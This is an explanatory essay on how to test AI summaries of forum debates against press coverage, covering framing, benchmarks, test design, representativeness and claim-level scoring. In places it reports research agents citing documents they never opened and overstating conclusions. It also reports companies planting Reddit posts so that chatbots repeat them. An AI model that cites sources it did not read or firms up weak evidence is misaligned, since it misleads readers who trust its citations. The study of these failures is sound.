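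Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, studied this loss in AI summaries of news articles. They assumed that journalists use or quote morally charged words on purpose, and designed a method to retain them. In automated tests and in ratings by crowd workers and experts, the method preserved more of the moral framing without lowering the overall quality of the summaries. A thread is harder to summarise this way because each camp has its own charged vocabulary. A summary that keeps "death trap" also has to attribute the phrase to the camp that uses it, or it will favour that camp.

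The order of the comments can affect emphasis too. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do. On a forum that shows the most popular comments first, a summary might therefore open with the majority's concerns and present everything else as a reply to them.

Users can introduce framing through the questions they ask. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more overstatement when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. Such a question presupposes a winner, and the systems dropped qualifications when justifying their choice. Asking "Who has the better case on the high street?" risks the same problem, which a user can avoid by asking "What does each side argue?"

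One check is to list the loaded words in the summary and find out who in the thread used each one. Another is to shuffle the comments, reword the request neutrally and run the model again several times. If the emphasis consistently changes with the order or the wording, that emphasis did not come from the debate.

### Agreement that nobody reached

In the invented thread, a third of the commenters want the cars back immediately, but a fair-sounding summary could still say, "Residents agree that the street needs fewer cars, but want a longer trial." A summary usually has a single voice, so two contradictory statements side by side can read like a mistake, and stating a middle position avoids this. Models may also under-report minority views, which makes the debate look more harmonious than it was.

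Guan measured a factual version of this error, using 245 news stories on which outlets had published conflicting reports, such as one counting 30 dead and another 47. When a model wrote the summary in one go, it reported both sides of only 18 per cent of the conflicts. It usually gave one value as if the outlets agreed.

Singha Roy and colleagues studied a less clear-cut version that they call *smoothing*, in which a conclusion is firmer or broader than the cited evidence warrants. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. One report addressed how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. It advised that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic,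 not permanently frozen", although its own sources included evidence that freezing works.

A human checker would do well to copy their second agent. Wherever the summary refers to agreement or consensus, the checker should look for comments that contradict it, because someone who looks only for supporting comments will nearly always find some.

### Error rates for current models

One widely used leaderboard for faithful summaries comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting *hallucinations*, meaning statements that the input does not support. Vectara gives each model a set of articles and tells it to summarise each one using only that article's text. A detector then scores each summary, and the model's hallucination rate is the share that fail.

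In late 2025, Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, including longer and more difficult ones of up to 32,000 tokens. Error rates were much higher than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10 per cent. Models made more errors on longer articles, and more on technical text than on plain text. All of these models are now about a year old.

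The detector is itself a model and makes mistakes. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) examined its limits in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and proposed instead using a language model to judge summaries with the help of examples that people have labelled. Several of the researchers work at Vectara.

Even the harder leaderboard probably understates how difficult it is to summarise a debate. An article usually has one author whose claims mostly fit together, but a thread may have hundreds who contradict each other, so the model has to track who holds which view. The detector checks only whether the input supports a statement. "The closure is killing trade" might pass because someone in the thread wrote it, and so could a joke. The detector doesn't penalise omissions, so a summary that left out every supporter of the closure could still get a perfect score.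 A busy thread can also run well beyond 32,000 tokens, the length of Vectara's longest articles.

Leaderboards of this kind also lack a human baseline. Liu and colleagues provide one for fairly recent models. They compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five sets of documents, one of which contained news stories from several outlets. Crowd workers, who did not know who wrote each summary, ranked the human one above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale, but GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence.

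Several earlier studies found that people preferred the models' summaries or thought them about equal. Liu and colleagues argue that those studies often asked for a single overall verdict, which rewards fluent writing. Their own result suggests that a test of news articles against model summaries should score faithfulness separately from readability. The result does not show that reporters would win such a test, because summarising supplied documents is a different task from reporting a story.

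The figures for the newest models come from Singha Roy and colleagues. The table shows the results for the largest of their four question sets. A score of 3 or more means the smoothing could materially mislead.

| System | Conclusions scored | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 430 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 443 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 445 | 51% | 4% |
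| QUEST (open-source) | 404 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 435 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 408 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93% | 35% |

These rates are well above Vectara's, but they cover only the main conclusions of each report, where overstatement is most likely. The true rates may also be lower, because a person who rescored a sample agreed with the judge on only 62 per cent of the conclusions it had scored 3 or more. The systems were also answering research questions from documents they had found themselves. That is harder than summarising a thread because they had to choose their sources, but easier because scientific papers contain few jokes that could be misread.

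### What reduces the errors

Reporting of disagreement improves most when the system collects claims before it writes. In Guan's procedure, a model first breaks each document into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that can be judged true or false by themselves, and copies the words each one is based on. Ordinary software then searches the document for those words and discards the claim if it can't find a close match. The system groups claims that mean the same thing and marks pairs that contradict each other. The model writes the summary only after these steps, ending every sentence with labels identifying the claims it used. A final check repairs or deletes sentences that their sources don't fully support.

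With this procedure, the share of conflicts reported from both sides rose from 18 to 61 per cent. In a separate evaluation, human annotators judged that the sources fully supported 89 per cent of the claims it produced, against 68 per cent for a model writing in one go. They also needed 9 seconds to check each claim instead of 31, because the citations led to short passages rather than whole documents. The procedure costs about eight times as much to run.

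The system still missed 39 per cent of the conflicts, and it was only 73 per cent accurate in attributing the two sides to the right sources. It can also misread a passage or merge two claims that differ slightly. It looks for statements that cannot both be true, which would be another weakness on a forum. "I want a quiet street" and "I want to park outside the bakery" are both true of the people who wrote them, even though these wishes are central to the dispute.

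Adding citations after writing works nearly as well for accuracy. When Guan tested this, citation precision was 79 per cent, against 84, but 11 per cent of the sentences had no citation. Hagar and colleagues also found fewer errors in NotebookLM, which cites its sources, than in the other two tools, though the difference could be due to chance in a sample of 40 answers.

A simpler remedy is to give the model the full text and specific instructions on how to hedge. Many of the research agents had cited pages without reading them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. Either change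 alone had much less effect; with only the documents, Sonnet 5's share fell to 51 per cent.

This seems to contradict Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that asking for accuracy backfired. But they only told the models to avoid inaccuracies, without explaining how strongly to word a conclusion, and they tested older models. When summarising a thread, asking the model to name who holds each view and to report disagreements as disagreements would probably work better than asking it to "be accurate".

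Peters and Chin-Yee had more success with *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. Users cannot change the setting in most chat windows, although developers often can.

None of these remedies is designed to handle jokes. A claim-first system might have copied the posts about Klay Thompson's bricks word for word, cited them correctly and still misread them as reports of a crime. But a reader who followed the citation would have found basketball fans complaining about a bad game.

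## Choosing the debates and the material each writer gets

People who believe that language models describe disputes better than the press can usually name an article that got a dispute badly wrong. A test made up of such articles would favour the model, because almost any second account would improve on the worst original coverage. A tester can also unintentionally bias the result through the choice of thread, the date each writer stops reading, or the material each writer gets.

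The following numbers for the invented high street replace the looser ones above. The local newspaper has published one article about the closure, and the forum thread has 400 comments by 160 people. Of these, 80 people favour the closure, 48 oppose it and 24 want the street closed only at weekends. The remaining 8 say the council's traffic count is unsound.

### Drawing up the list of disputes

The simplest way to guard against cherry-picking is to fix the outlets, topics and dates before reading the articles. A tester might list every dispute over a road closure or school merger that five named newspapers covered between March and June, publish the list, and draw from it at random. Anyone can then check whether an awkward case is missing from the results.

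Researchers who study online arguments already use rules to keep their own preferences out of the choice of topic. For *Beyond ad hominem attacks*, a study of replies to news commentary, researchers looked for topics in both Google's trending searches and a debating forum on Reddit. A single list might have included topics that interested only one platform's users. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) had GPT-4 propose 20 divisive topics for each subreddit (a user-run Reddit community) they studied, then asked active members to check whether the topics were relevant and acceptable to discuss.

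For local disputes, a public register may be a better place to find debates than the press or the forum. People often start a thread because they think an article is wrong, so a sample of popular threads would contain too many inaccurate articles. A council's register of traffic orders avoids this, since neither journalists nor forum users decide what goes on it. Some entries will have no article or no thread, and the tester should report how many. If only one road closure in ten attracts a real discussion, the result applies only to those closures.

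Some of the disputes must involve facts that were later settled, for example by an official inquiry, so that testers can score the accounts on the central question. But picking settled disputes with hindsight introduces a bias. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which looks at tests that ask models to "predict" past events. They point out that news reports favour things that happened over things that unsurprisingly did not. For example, a tester searching old news for settled disputes about street closures would find the one where an inquest blamed a delayed ambulance, but miss the dozen where ambulances arrived on time and nobody wrote about it.

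Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The closure in the invented town qualifies because the council had promised to publish ambulance response times by September, whatever they showed. Disputes about values never settle this way, but they still belong in the sample because they make up much of what people argue about, and a tester can score the accounts on everything except who was right.

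### Which article and which thread

"Better than the press" could mean better than one article or better than everything the newspapers published. A large paper might run a news report on Monday and an interview with shopkeepers on Wednesday, so an argument missing from the first may appear in the second. If the question is what a reader with five minutes should read, a single article is the right comparison. If the claim is that the press ignored an argument, the tester has to search all the coverage. A tester can do both with little extra work by scoring the main article and then looking for the missing arguments in the rest of the coverage.

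Columnists are supposed to take a side, so their columns shouldn't be scored for balance. A comparison with a single article should therefore use a news report or an explainer. In a comparison with all the press coverage, columns can count when scoring which arguments were included, since a newspaper that prints an argument has put it in front of its readers.

Threads on the same subject can also differ widely. *Reader Responses to Online Reporting of Tagged Bird Behavior* (2025) compared how readers of three websites commented on scientists fitting birds with tracking tags. At The Conversation, where academics write for the public, 49 per cent of commenters gave an opinion on the tags, compared with 28 per cent at the Daily Mail and 14 per cent at the Guardian. The samples were small, but a model summarising the Guardian thread would have had much less debate to describe. The tester therefore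 needs a rule for choosing threads too, such as taking the longest one on a named forum in the first three weeks.

### Why the plain comparison is unfair

Suppose the tester compares the newspaper's article with a model's summary of the thread. In the invented town, the article appears on the day the barriers go up, and the first comment links to it. Over the next three weeks, commenters quote the article, a bus driver corrects its description of the new route, and somebody posts the minutes of a later council meeting. The model is given all of this, including the article its summary will be compared with. Its summary may also be longer, because the editor limited the reporter to 400 words and nobody set a limit for the model.

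To remove the hindsight, the tester can set a cut-off later than the original article, say three weeks after the barriers went up, and ask a journalist to write a new account using only what was available by then. Stopping the thread when the article appeared would in many cases leave no thread to summarise. The tester can keep quotations from the article in the thread, because many comments reply to them, then mark the claims in the summary that first appeared in the article and report the summary's score with and without those claims.

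All the accounts should have the same word limit, because a longer text can fit in more arguments. The limit does remove a convenience of models, which can produce a summary of any length on request. A second round without the limit would show how useful that convenience is.

### Keeping later information out

Once the tester has chosen a cut-off date, the writers should work from saved copies of the material as it stood on that date. An ordinary web search with a date filter is not good enough, because it can return later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages relevant to about 390 forecasting questions, with filters set to return only pages from before each question opened. At least one page contained major information from after the question opened for 71 per cent of the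 questions on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 per cent of the questions on Google and 55 per cent on DuckDuckGo.

Some of the pages were old ones that their owners had kept updating. On others, the later information was outside the article itself. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Dates on pages could also be wrong. One page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

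The leaks made a forecasting model look far better than it was. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly. Another copy of the same model sorted the pages into clean and leaky. It agreed with human labels on 76 per cent of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers recommend frozen, time-stamped copies of pages but did not test how well these work.

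Newspaper articles also change after publication, so the tester has to specify which version to use. The website News Sniffer stores numbered versions of news stories, including The Guardian's *Oxford Street will be pedestrianised as soon as possible, says London mayor* (2025). The first version shows what the reporter knew at the time, while using the version at the cut-off date gives the newspaper credit for its corrections. The cut-off version is fairer if the thread also includes corrections.

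Saved copies do not help if the model's training data covered the dispute. Developers publish a cut-off date for that data, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. One version of GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers' prompt gave the cut-off as November 2023, the model described their meeting of 15 November. The description may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer limit if the tester turns off web search and the developer does not add newer facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation.

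The dispute should be newer than the model but old enough for somebody to have settled the facts, and these two requirements conflict. The tester can meet both by collecting the accounts while the dispute is still going on, storing them unchanged, and scoring them once the facts are settled. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model, so the result will describe a slightly old one. Journalists can have hindsight too, so the tester should recruit ones who have not followed the dispute, perhaps from another part of the country.

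### Separating the writer from the material

Even with these precautions, the journalist's article and the model's summary still differ in both author and source material. A *two-by-two design* separates the effects of these differences. For each dispute, the tester has a journalist and a model each write two accounts, one from the reporting material (interview transcripts, council papers and the like) and one from the discussion thread.

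The writers of the four accounts need the same instructions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same task instructions, response format and access to tools. For the human group, it recommends a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, but working journalists are the better choice here because the claim is about the press.

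Suppose the test produces these invented average scores, from 0 to 1, on a measure such as coverage:

| Writer | Reporting material | Discussion thread |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Model | 0.74 | 0.84 |

In this example, the model's summary of the thread scores 0.84 and the journalist's article from reporting scores 0.78, so the model leads by 0.06. But a journalist who reads the thread scores 0.86. Switching from the reporting material to the thread adds 0.08 to the journalist's score and 0.10 to the model's. Replacing the journalist with the model lowers the score by 0.04 on the reporting material and by 0.02 on the thread. The model therefore leads only because it read the thread and the journalist did not, since the 0.08 gained from the thread outweighs the 0.02 lost by replacing the journalist.

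If the journalist had scored only 0.76 on the thread, the thread would have been no help to a human writer, and the model's higher score would be due to its ability to process 400 comments. Even with the numbers in the table, the model may be the practical choice, because it can summarise the thread in under a minute and few newspapers would pay a journalist to spend an afternoon on it for an extra 0.02.

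The design does not measure a reporter's ability to gather information, because both writers receive what the reporter gathered. If the model had scored higher on the reporting material, that would have shown that a model can write up a reporter's notes, but it would not have supported doing without the reporter. The scoring standard must also favour neither kind of material, so the tester cannot list the debate's arguments from the thread alone. Faithfulness scores can show which writer handled the same material better, but they cannot be used to judge which material was better.

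A journalist who has read the thread can't forget it before writing from the interviews, so different journalists have to write the two versions, and the tester should assign them at random. The same model can write both, starting afresh each time. Newspapers rarely hand over their notes, which may identify confidential sources, so the tester may have to commission new interviews. The published article can stay in the test as a fifth account, to show what the newspaper's readers got. A third column, in which both writers receive the interviews and the thread together, would show whether the thread adds anything to good reporting.

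### How far commenters differ from the public

A thread can improve an account's coverage of the arguments and still give a false impression of how many people hold them. In a London dispute over cycle lanes, emails to the council and a survey gave opposite pictures of residents' views. The borough of Kensington and Chelsea removed new lanes from Kensington High Street in December 2020, after seven weeks. *An open letter from Cllr Thalassites*, which defended the decision, reported that the council had received over 1,000 emails, 58 per cent of them in favour of the lanes. Among people who said they lived in the borough, however, 69 per cent were against. A survey of 1,000 residents then found 56 per cent for the lanes and 30 per cent against, according to London Cycling Campaign's *K&C residents want cycle tracks back says independent survey* (2021).

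The Greater London Authority described the survey's sample as representative, which the emails were not. Transport for London, which paid for the survey, had an interest in the result because the city's mayor was calling for the lanes to return. But the survey's wording alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 31 and 56 per cent support. A faithful model summary of the residents' emails would have left readers believing that residents opposed the lanes.

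Offline, too, the people who comment can differ from the wider public. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2018) examined the minutes of planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston, and reports that 63 per cent of comments opposed the proposed housing and about 15 per cent supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56 per cent of voters in those places had backed a state law that promotes affordable housing. People may support housing in general but oppose a block next door, so part of the gap reflects the difference between the two questions. The speakers were also on average nearly eight years older than other voters, and more likely to be men.

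Self-selected responses sometimes match a poll. In 2025 London's mayor consulted the public about closing Oxford Street to traffic, and 66 per cent of those who answered were in favour. The Greater London Authority's *Oxford Street Transformation* (2025) notes that an earlier YouGov poll had found 63 per cent support among Londoners. The match depends on treating all Londoners as the public. Highways Magazine, citing the BBC, reported that in a previous consultation 62 per cent of visitors supported the plan, but only 34 per cent of residents and 19 per cent of local business owners. YouGov also found Londoners much more reluctant to see pedestrian-only streets in their own area. A tester comparing a thread with public opinion has to decide beforehand which people to count as the public.

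Many people have no view to post. *LTNs popular and effective, leaked report says* (Eichler, 2024) describes a government report on four English low-traffic neighbourhoods, where councils restrict through traffic. It found that 45 per cent of residents supported the scheme and 21 per cent opposed it. Nearly 60 per cent did not know they lived in one, so they would rarely appear in a thread about it.

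Others have a view but don't post it. Zhao and colleagues surveyed members of 12 political subreddits and received 439 responses. People who believed that most of the community disagreed with them stayed silent 72 per cent of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They also found that 74 per cent of the links on r/politics, a large forum for US politics, went to liberal-leaning sources, while 59 per cent of its active members described themselves as liberal. A source's leaning is only a rough guide to the opinion of the person who shares it, but the larger share of liberal links is consistent with the survey's finding that people in a perceived minority post less.

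A few people write much of what remains. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, set up six private subreddits and admitted 520 Americans to discuss politics for four weeks. Only 331 of them commented, averaging about 17 comments each, and one wrote 114. People who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to write nothing. Among those who did comment, however, people tended to comment more if they had these impressions or if their views were further from the group's. This need not contradict Zhao and colleagues, because most dissenters may stay silent while a few argue constantly.

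A model should therefore count people instead of comments. If the 48 opponents in the invented thread wrote 200 of the 400 comments, a model that judged opinion by volume would report an even split, although opponents make up 30 per cent of the participants. The model should also call the participants "commenters", not "residents". Manchester City Council took this approach when 40 people left 109 comments on a real street scheme, saying that so few views could not represent the local population but were essential in designing safer streets.

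### Votes, moderators and planted posts

Websites usually hide some comments and promote others. On Reddit, users vote posts up or down, and the score affects how many people see them. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25 per cent of daily visitors vote on what they view. The researchers gave new posts a single vote at random and found that one upvote raised the average final score and one downvote lowered it. If comments behave similarly, a model that reads only the top 50 may be reading comments that ranked highly because of chance early votes. A tester can avoid this by exporting the whole thread, removing the scores and putting the comments in time order.

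Exporting the thread will not recover comments that moderators have deleted. In *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024), Justin Huang of the University of Michigan, who studied more than a hundred subreddits, says that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. A summary could be faithful to every surviving comment and still miss a position that moderators had removed. Saving the thread several times during the discussion would show how much disappears.

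Some comments come from people paid to write them. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. The moderators said companies selling the products were planting posts for chatbots to pick up. Reddit said its systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year, according to TNW's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*. Nobody knows how many they missed. One marketer told reporters that her clients' posts had appeared in ChatGPT's answers within a day.

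Campaigns by sincere people raise a milder version of the problem. The Oxford Street consultation received 937 emails through the London Cycling Campaign. Officials classed a response as part of a campaign if its text was largely identical to others or if it came through a campaign's website. They left out campaign responses containing only the standard text, though including them would have raised support only from 66 to 67 per cent. Testers could apply the same rules to threads and publish the figures with and without the excluded posts. They should also save the threads before announcing the test, so that nobody has a reason to flood them.

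### When the community is a party to the dispute

The r/biohackers ban is disputed, and the forum is on one side. The moderators explained their reasons to their own members, in a space they control. A model could summarise that discussion accurately and still give readers only the moderators' case, whereas an editor would expect a reporter to call the companies. The same problem arises when a cyclists' forum discusses a cycle lane, or when users of X discuss a complaint against X.

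Moderators who are party to a dispute could also delete criticism of themselves, as Reddit users sometimes allege. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found this to be rare. In the average community studied, moderators removed 102 posts and comments that did not mention them for every one that did. The ratio alone doesn't show that moderators leave criticism up, because posts about moderators may be just as rare among those that stay up. It also includes ordinary periods, and deletions may rise during a dispute.

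The tester should flag these disputes before reading any of the accounts and report their results separately, since the thread is likely to help least here. If the other side has a forum, adding a thread from it would give the model something closer to what a reporter gathers. The tester should also flag, in the same way, disputes in which the newspaper has a stake. When publishers are demanding payment from AI companies, for example, a newspaper's article about it is an account by one of the parties.

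## Scoring accuracy and grounding claim by claim

A single verdict on a whole text is too coarse a measure of accuracy, because an article with one wrong date and an article with ten invented quotations would both be marked inaccurate. Researchers therefore often split a text into atomic claims, check each one, and report the share that pass.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to biographies written by three chatbots. Freelancers split each biography into short factual statements, and a second group checked whether Wikipedia supported each one. About 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements, so a single verdict on each of those sentences would have been misleading. On average, Wikipedia supported 58 per cent of the statements in a ChatGPT biography, but the study tested an early version of ChatGPT.

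The researchers chose biographies because biographies contain few opinions. They warn that the method does not work where facts are debatable or sources often conflict. A local dispute has both problems. The tester can reduce these problems by separating what people said from whether it was true, and by deciding in advance which evidence counts.

### Splitting an account into claims

Suppose the invented article contains this sentence: "The shoe shop's owner told Tuesday's meeting that the closure had removed 40 parking spaces and was killing trade." The reporter is making three claims: that the owner spoke at the meeting, that she said the closure had removed 40 spaces, and that she said it was killing trade. The reporter is not claiming that trade is dying. Without the attribution to the owner, the reporter would be stating as fact that the closure had removed the spaces and was killing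 trade.

The checker should therefore score "X said Y" as a claim about what X said, and note in a separate column whether Y is true. That column will show when an account quotes someone correctly but repeats a falsehood without correcting it.

Language models can do most of the splitting of text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 model-extracted claims against the original texts. One claim misstated the text, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. The texts were biographies and answers about subjects such as science, so a person should still check claims extracted from a dispute, where more depends on who said what.

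*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives two useful tests for whether a text has been split well into claims. If the original text is true, every extracted claim must be true. Each claim must also be understandable by itself and keep the meaning it had in context. "It has hurt trade" fails because a checker cannot tell what "it" refers to. "The closure has hurt trade" fails if the sentence before it was "Opponents made several arguments," because the claim now presents an opponents' argument as fact.

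The same person or program should split both accounts into claims, because how finely they are split affects the score. A text with one error among ten claims scores 90 per cent, but splitting each of the nine correct claims in two raises its score to about 95 per cent.

### Three checks on each claim

The checker first asks whether the claim is true, using evidence that neither writer produced, such as the council's order, ambulance records or a recording of the meeting. If the claim is about what a commenter wrote, the comment is the evidence. A summary that reported only what people wrote in the thread would therefore get the same score for accuracy as for faithfulness.

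It helps to collect the evidence before checking claims, especially if a model will do some of the checking. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models rated how accurate claims were. Relying on built-in knowledge, they scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did better when the researchers gave them high-quality evidence.

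The checker then compares the claim with the input. Annotators for *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) used a separate label for sentences that the source did not support but outside evidence could verify, and they had to link to that evidence. In the invented town, the label would fit a summary that gave the correct end date for the trial when the thread gave the wrong date throughout.

Omitting the check against either the source document or outside evidence can change whether human or model summaries score higher. Liu and colleagues scored both kinds of summary with four claim-splitting tools. On a set of science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when claims were checked only against the source document. Their scores recovered when the researchers used outside evidence, because human writers had more often added true background. Across all five sets of documents,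 the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average against outside evidence.

Finally, the checker opens the source that the account cites for the claim and checks whether it supports the claim. The presence of a citation is weak evidence that a claim is supported. Min and colleagues found that an early version of Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, attached citations to 36 per cent of its supported sentences and 38 per cent of its unsupported ones.

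### The formulas and the claims they leave out

The three checks give three scores:

- *Accuracy* = true claims ÷ claims that the evidence can settle
- *Faithfulness* = claims that the input supports ÷ all factual claims
- *Grounding* = claims with a pointer to a source that supports them ÷ all factual claims

The grounding score counts a missing pointer and a wrong one as the same failure. To tell them apart, a tester can also report *citation precision*, the share of an account's pointers that lead to real support. An account with one correctly sourced claim and 39 unsourced ones would have perfect citation precision but a grounding score of 0.03. The organisers of a 2026 contest in writing fact-checking articles scored both the accuracy and the completeness of citations, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026).

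Some claims cannot be checked because they are too vague or because no evidence about them exists. Min and colleagues' method treated every claim as checkable, and *VERISCORE* (2024) corrected this by extracting only the verifiable ones. Vague claims are common. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) discarded about 42 per cent of the examples they had gathered from 14 fact-checking benchmarks because the statements were too vague to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

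Leaving out unsettled claims can overstate the accuracy of an account with many of them, so the tester should report how many there were. Suppose the evidence could settle only 35 of an account's 40 claims, and 32 of those were true. Accuracy would be 0.91 (32/35), but accuracy across all 40 claims could be anywhere from 0.80, if the other five were all false, to 0.93, if they were all true.

The tester leaves value judgements out of all three formulas unless the account attributes them to someone, but should record the unattributed ones as possible evidence of slant. The tester also leaves out predictions such as "Trade will recover by Christmas", even if the outcome is known by the time of scoring, because the outcome doesn't establish whether the forecast was made carefully. The checker can score "The mayor expects trade to recover by Christmas", because it is a claim about what the mayor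 expects.

### Scoring the high street accounts

In the invented example, the article and the summary each make 40 factual claims, and the evidence settles all of them.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Article | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| True | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 34 of 40 (0.85) |
| Supported by the input | Cannot be scored | 38 of 40 (0.95) |
| Traceable to a source that supports it | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 36 of 40 (0.90) |

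The summary scores higher on grounding but lower on accuracy, because people in the thread repeated false statements and the model included them. Only two of the summary's claims lack support in the thread, so at least four of its six false claims must have come from there. At least two of the false claims also have a correct pointer, since 36 claims have one and only 34 are true. One of these, the claim that the trial ends in June, links to a comment that gives that date, so a reader who followed the link would become more confident in a false claim.

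The accuracy scores differ by only two claims, too few to show from one debate that either writer is more reliable. They become more informative when the tester separates claims about what people said from claims about the closure itself:

| True claims (invented numbers) | Article | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| About what people said | 16 of 18 (0.89) | 23 of 24 (0.96) |
| About the closure itself | 20 of 22 (0.91) | 11 of 16 (0.69) |

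The summary is the better source for what residents are arguing, but the article is better for finding out when the street reopens. The split also shows that a model could easily raise its overall score by attributing claims to commenters. "Commenters say the trial ends in June" would have been true even though the date is wrong. That is better than stating the date as fact, which would be attribution drift, but the reader still wouldn't learn the real date.

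### Sources the reader cannot see

The article has no faithfulness score because the reporter's notes and recordings are private. Scoring it against the thread or the council's papers instead would penalise it for everything the reporter learned by asking people.

A low grounding score can be misleading, as doctors' discharge summaries show. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), Dua, Wolff and colleagues split summaries of 200 hospital stays into facts and used an automated checker to look for each one in the patient's earlier notes. The checker found support for only 18.8 per cent of the facts in the doctors' summaries, against about 65 per cent for two language models that had written from those notes. The doctors had also drawn on their own judgement, conversations with patients and plans for care after discharge, little of which was in the notes, so the unsupported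 facts weren't necessarily made up.

The tester should therefore leave the cell blank rather than enter a zero. If the tester commissioned the interviews, as in the two-by-two design, both writers worked from a known input, so the tester can score both for faithfulness. For an article already in print, the people quoted can confirm or dispute their own quotations, but their answers count towards accuracy.

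Anonymous sources cause a similar problem for grounding. If the article attributes a claim to "a council official", readers can't trace it, so the claim doesn't count as grounded, though the reporter knows who the official is and the editor may have checked. The tester can report these claims separately. If four of the article's ten untraceable claims came from an unnamed official, its grounding score would be 0.75 with those four counted as ungrounded and 0.85 with them counted as grounded.

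Forum users are often anonymous too. If a summary links to a comment by someone who claims to drive the number 12 bus, a reader can confirm what the person wrote but not that they drive the bus. The link therefore supports attributing the comment to "a commenter who says they drive the bus", but not to "a bus driver". Without this rule, the summary would get credit for citing a pseudonymous commenter while the article lost credit for citing an unnamed official.

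The tester also has to decide what counts as a pointer. Newspapers usually name a source in the text, while a model can link to a comment, so counting only links would penalise the newspaper for its house style. But a link is more useful to readers, because few will contact a named source to check a claim. The scores above count a named source as enough. A second score that counts only links and published documents would show how much of the article a reader could check in practice.

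### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Checking by hand is slow and cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic checker. For each chatbot, at least one version of the checker came within two percentage points of the score that people gave. But the version that did best on ChatGPT scored Perplexity nearly ten points too low. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a checker's overall score can be accurate even when many of its verdicts on individual claims are wrong.

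Developers now usually test claim checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of about 29,000 claims, each with a document and a human label. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the test is whether the document supports the claim. It therefore measures how well a tool judges faithfulness or checks a citation, not how well it judges accuracy.

Checkers are usually scored by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing scores 50 per cent. *ThinknCheck* (2026) lists 75.3 per cent for GPT-4 and 77.4 for MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker from 2024, and reports 78.1 for a new model with about a seventh of MiniCheck's parameters. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported in *GauntletScore* that a system combining the verdicts of three models scored 79.5, level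 with the best published rival. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system.

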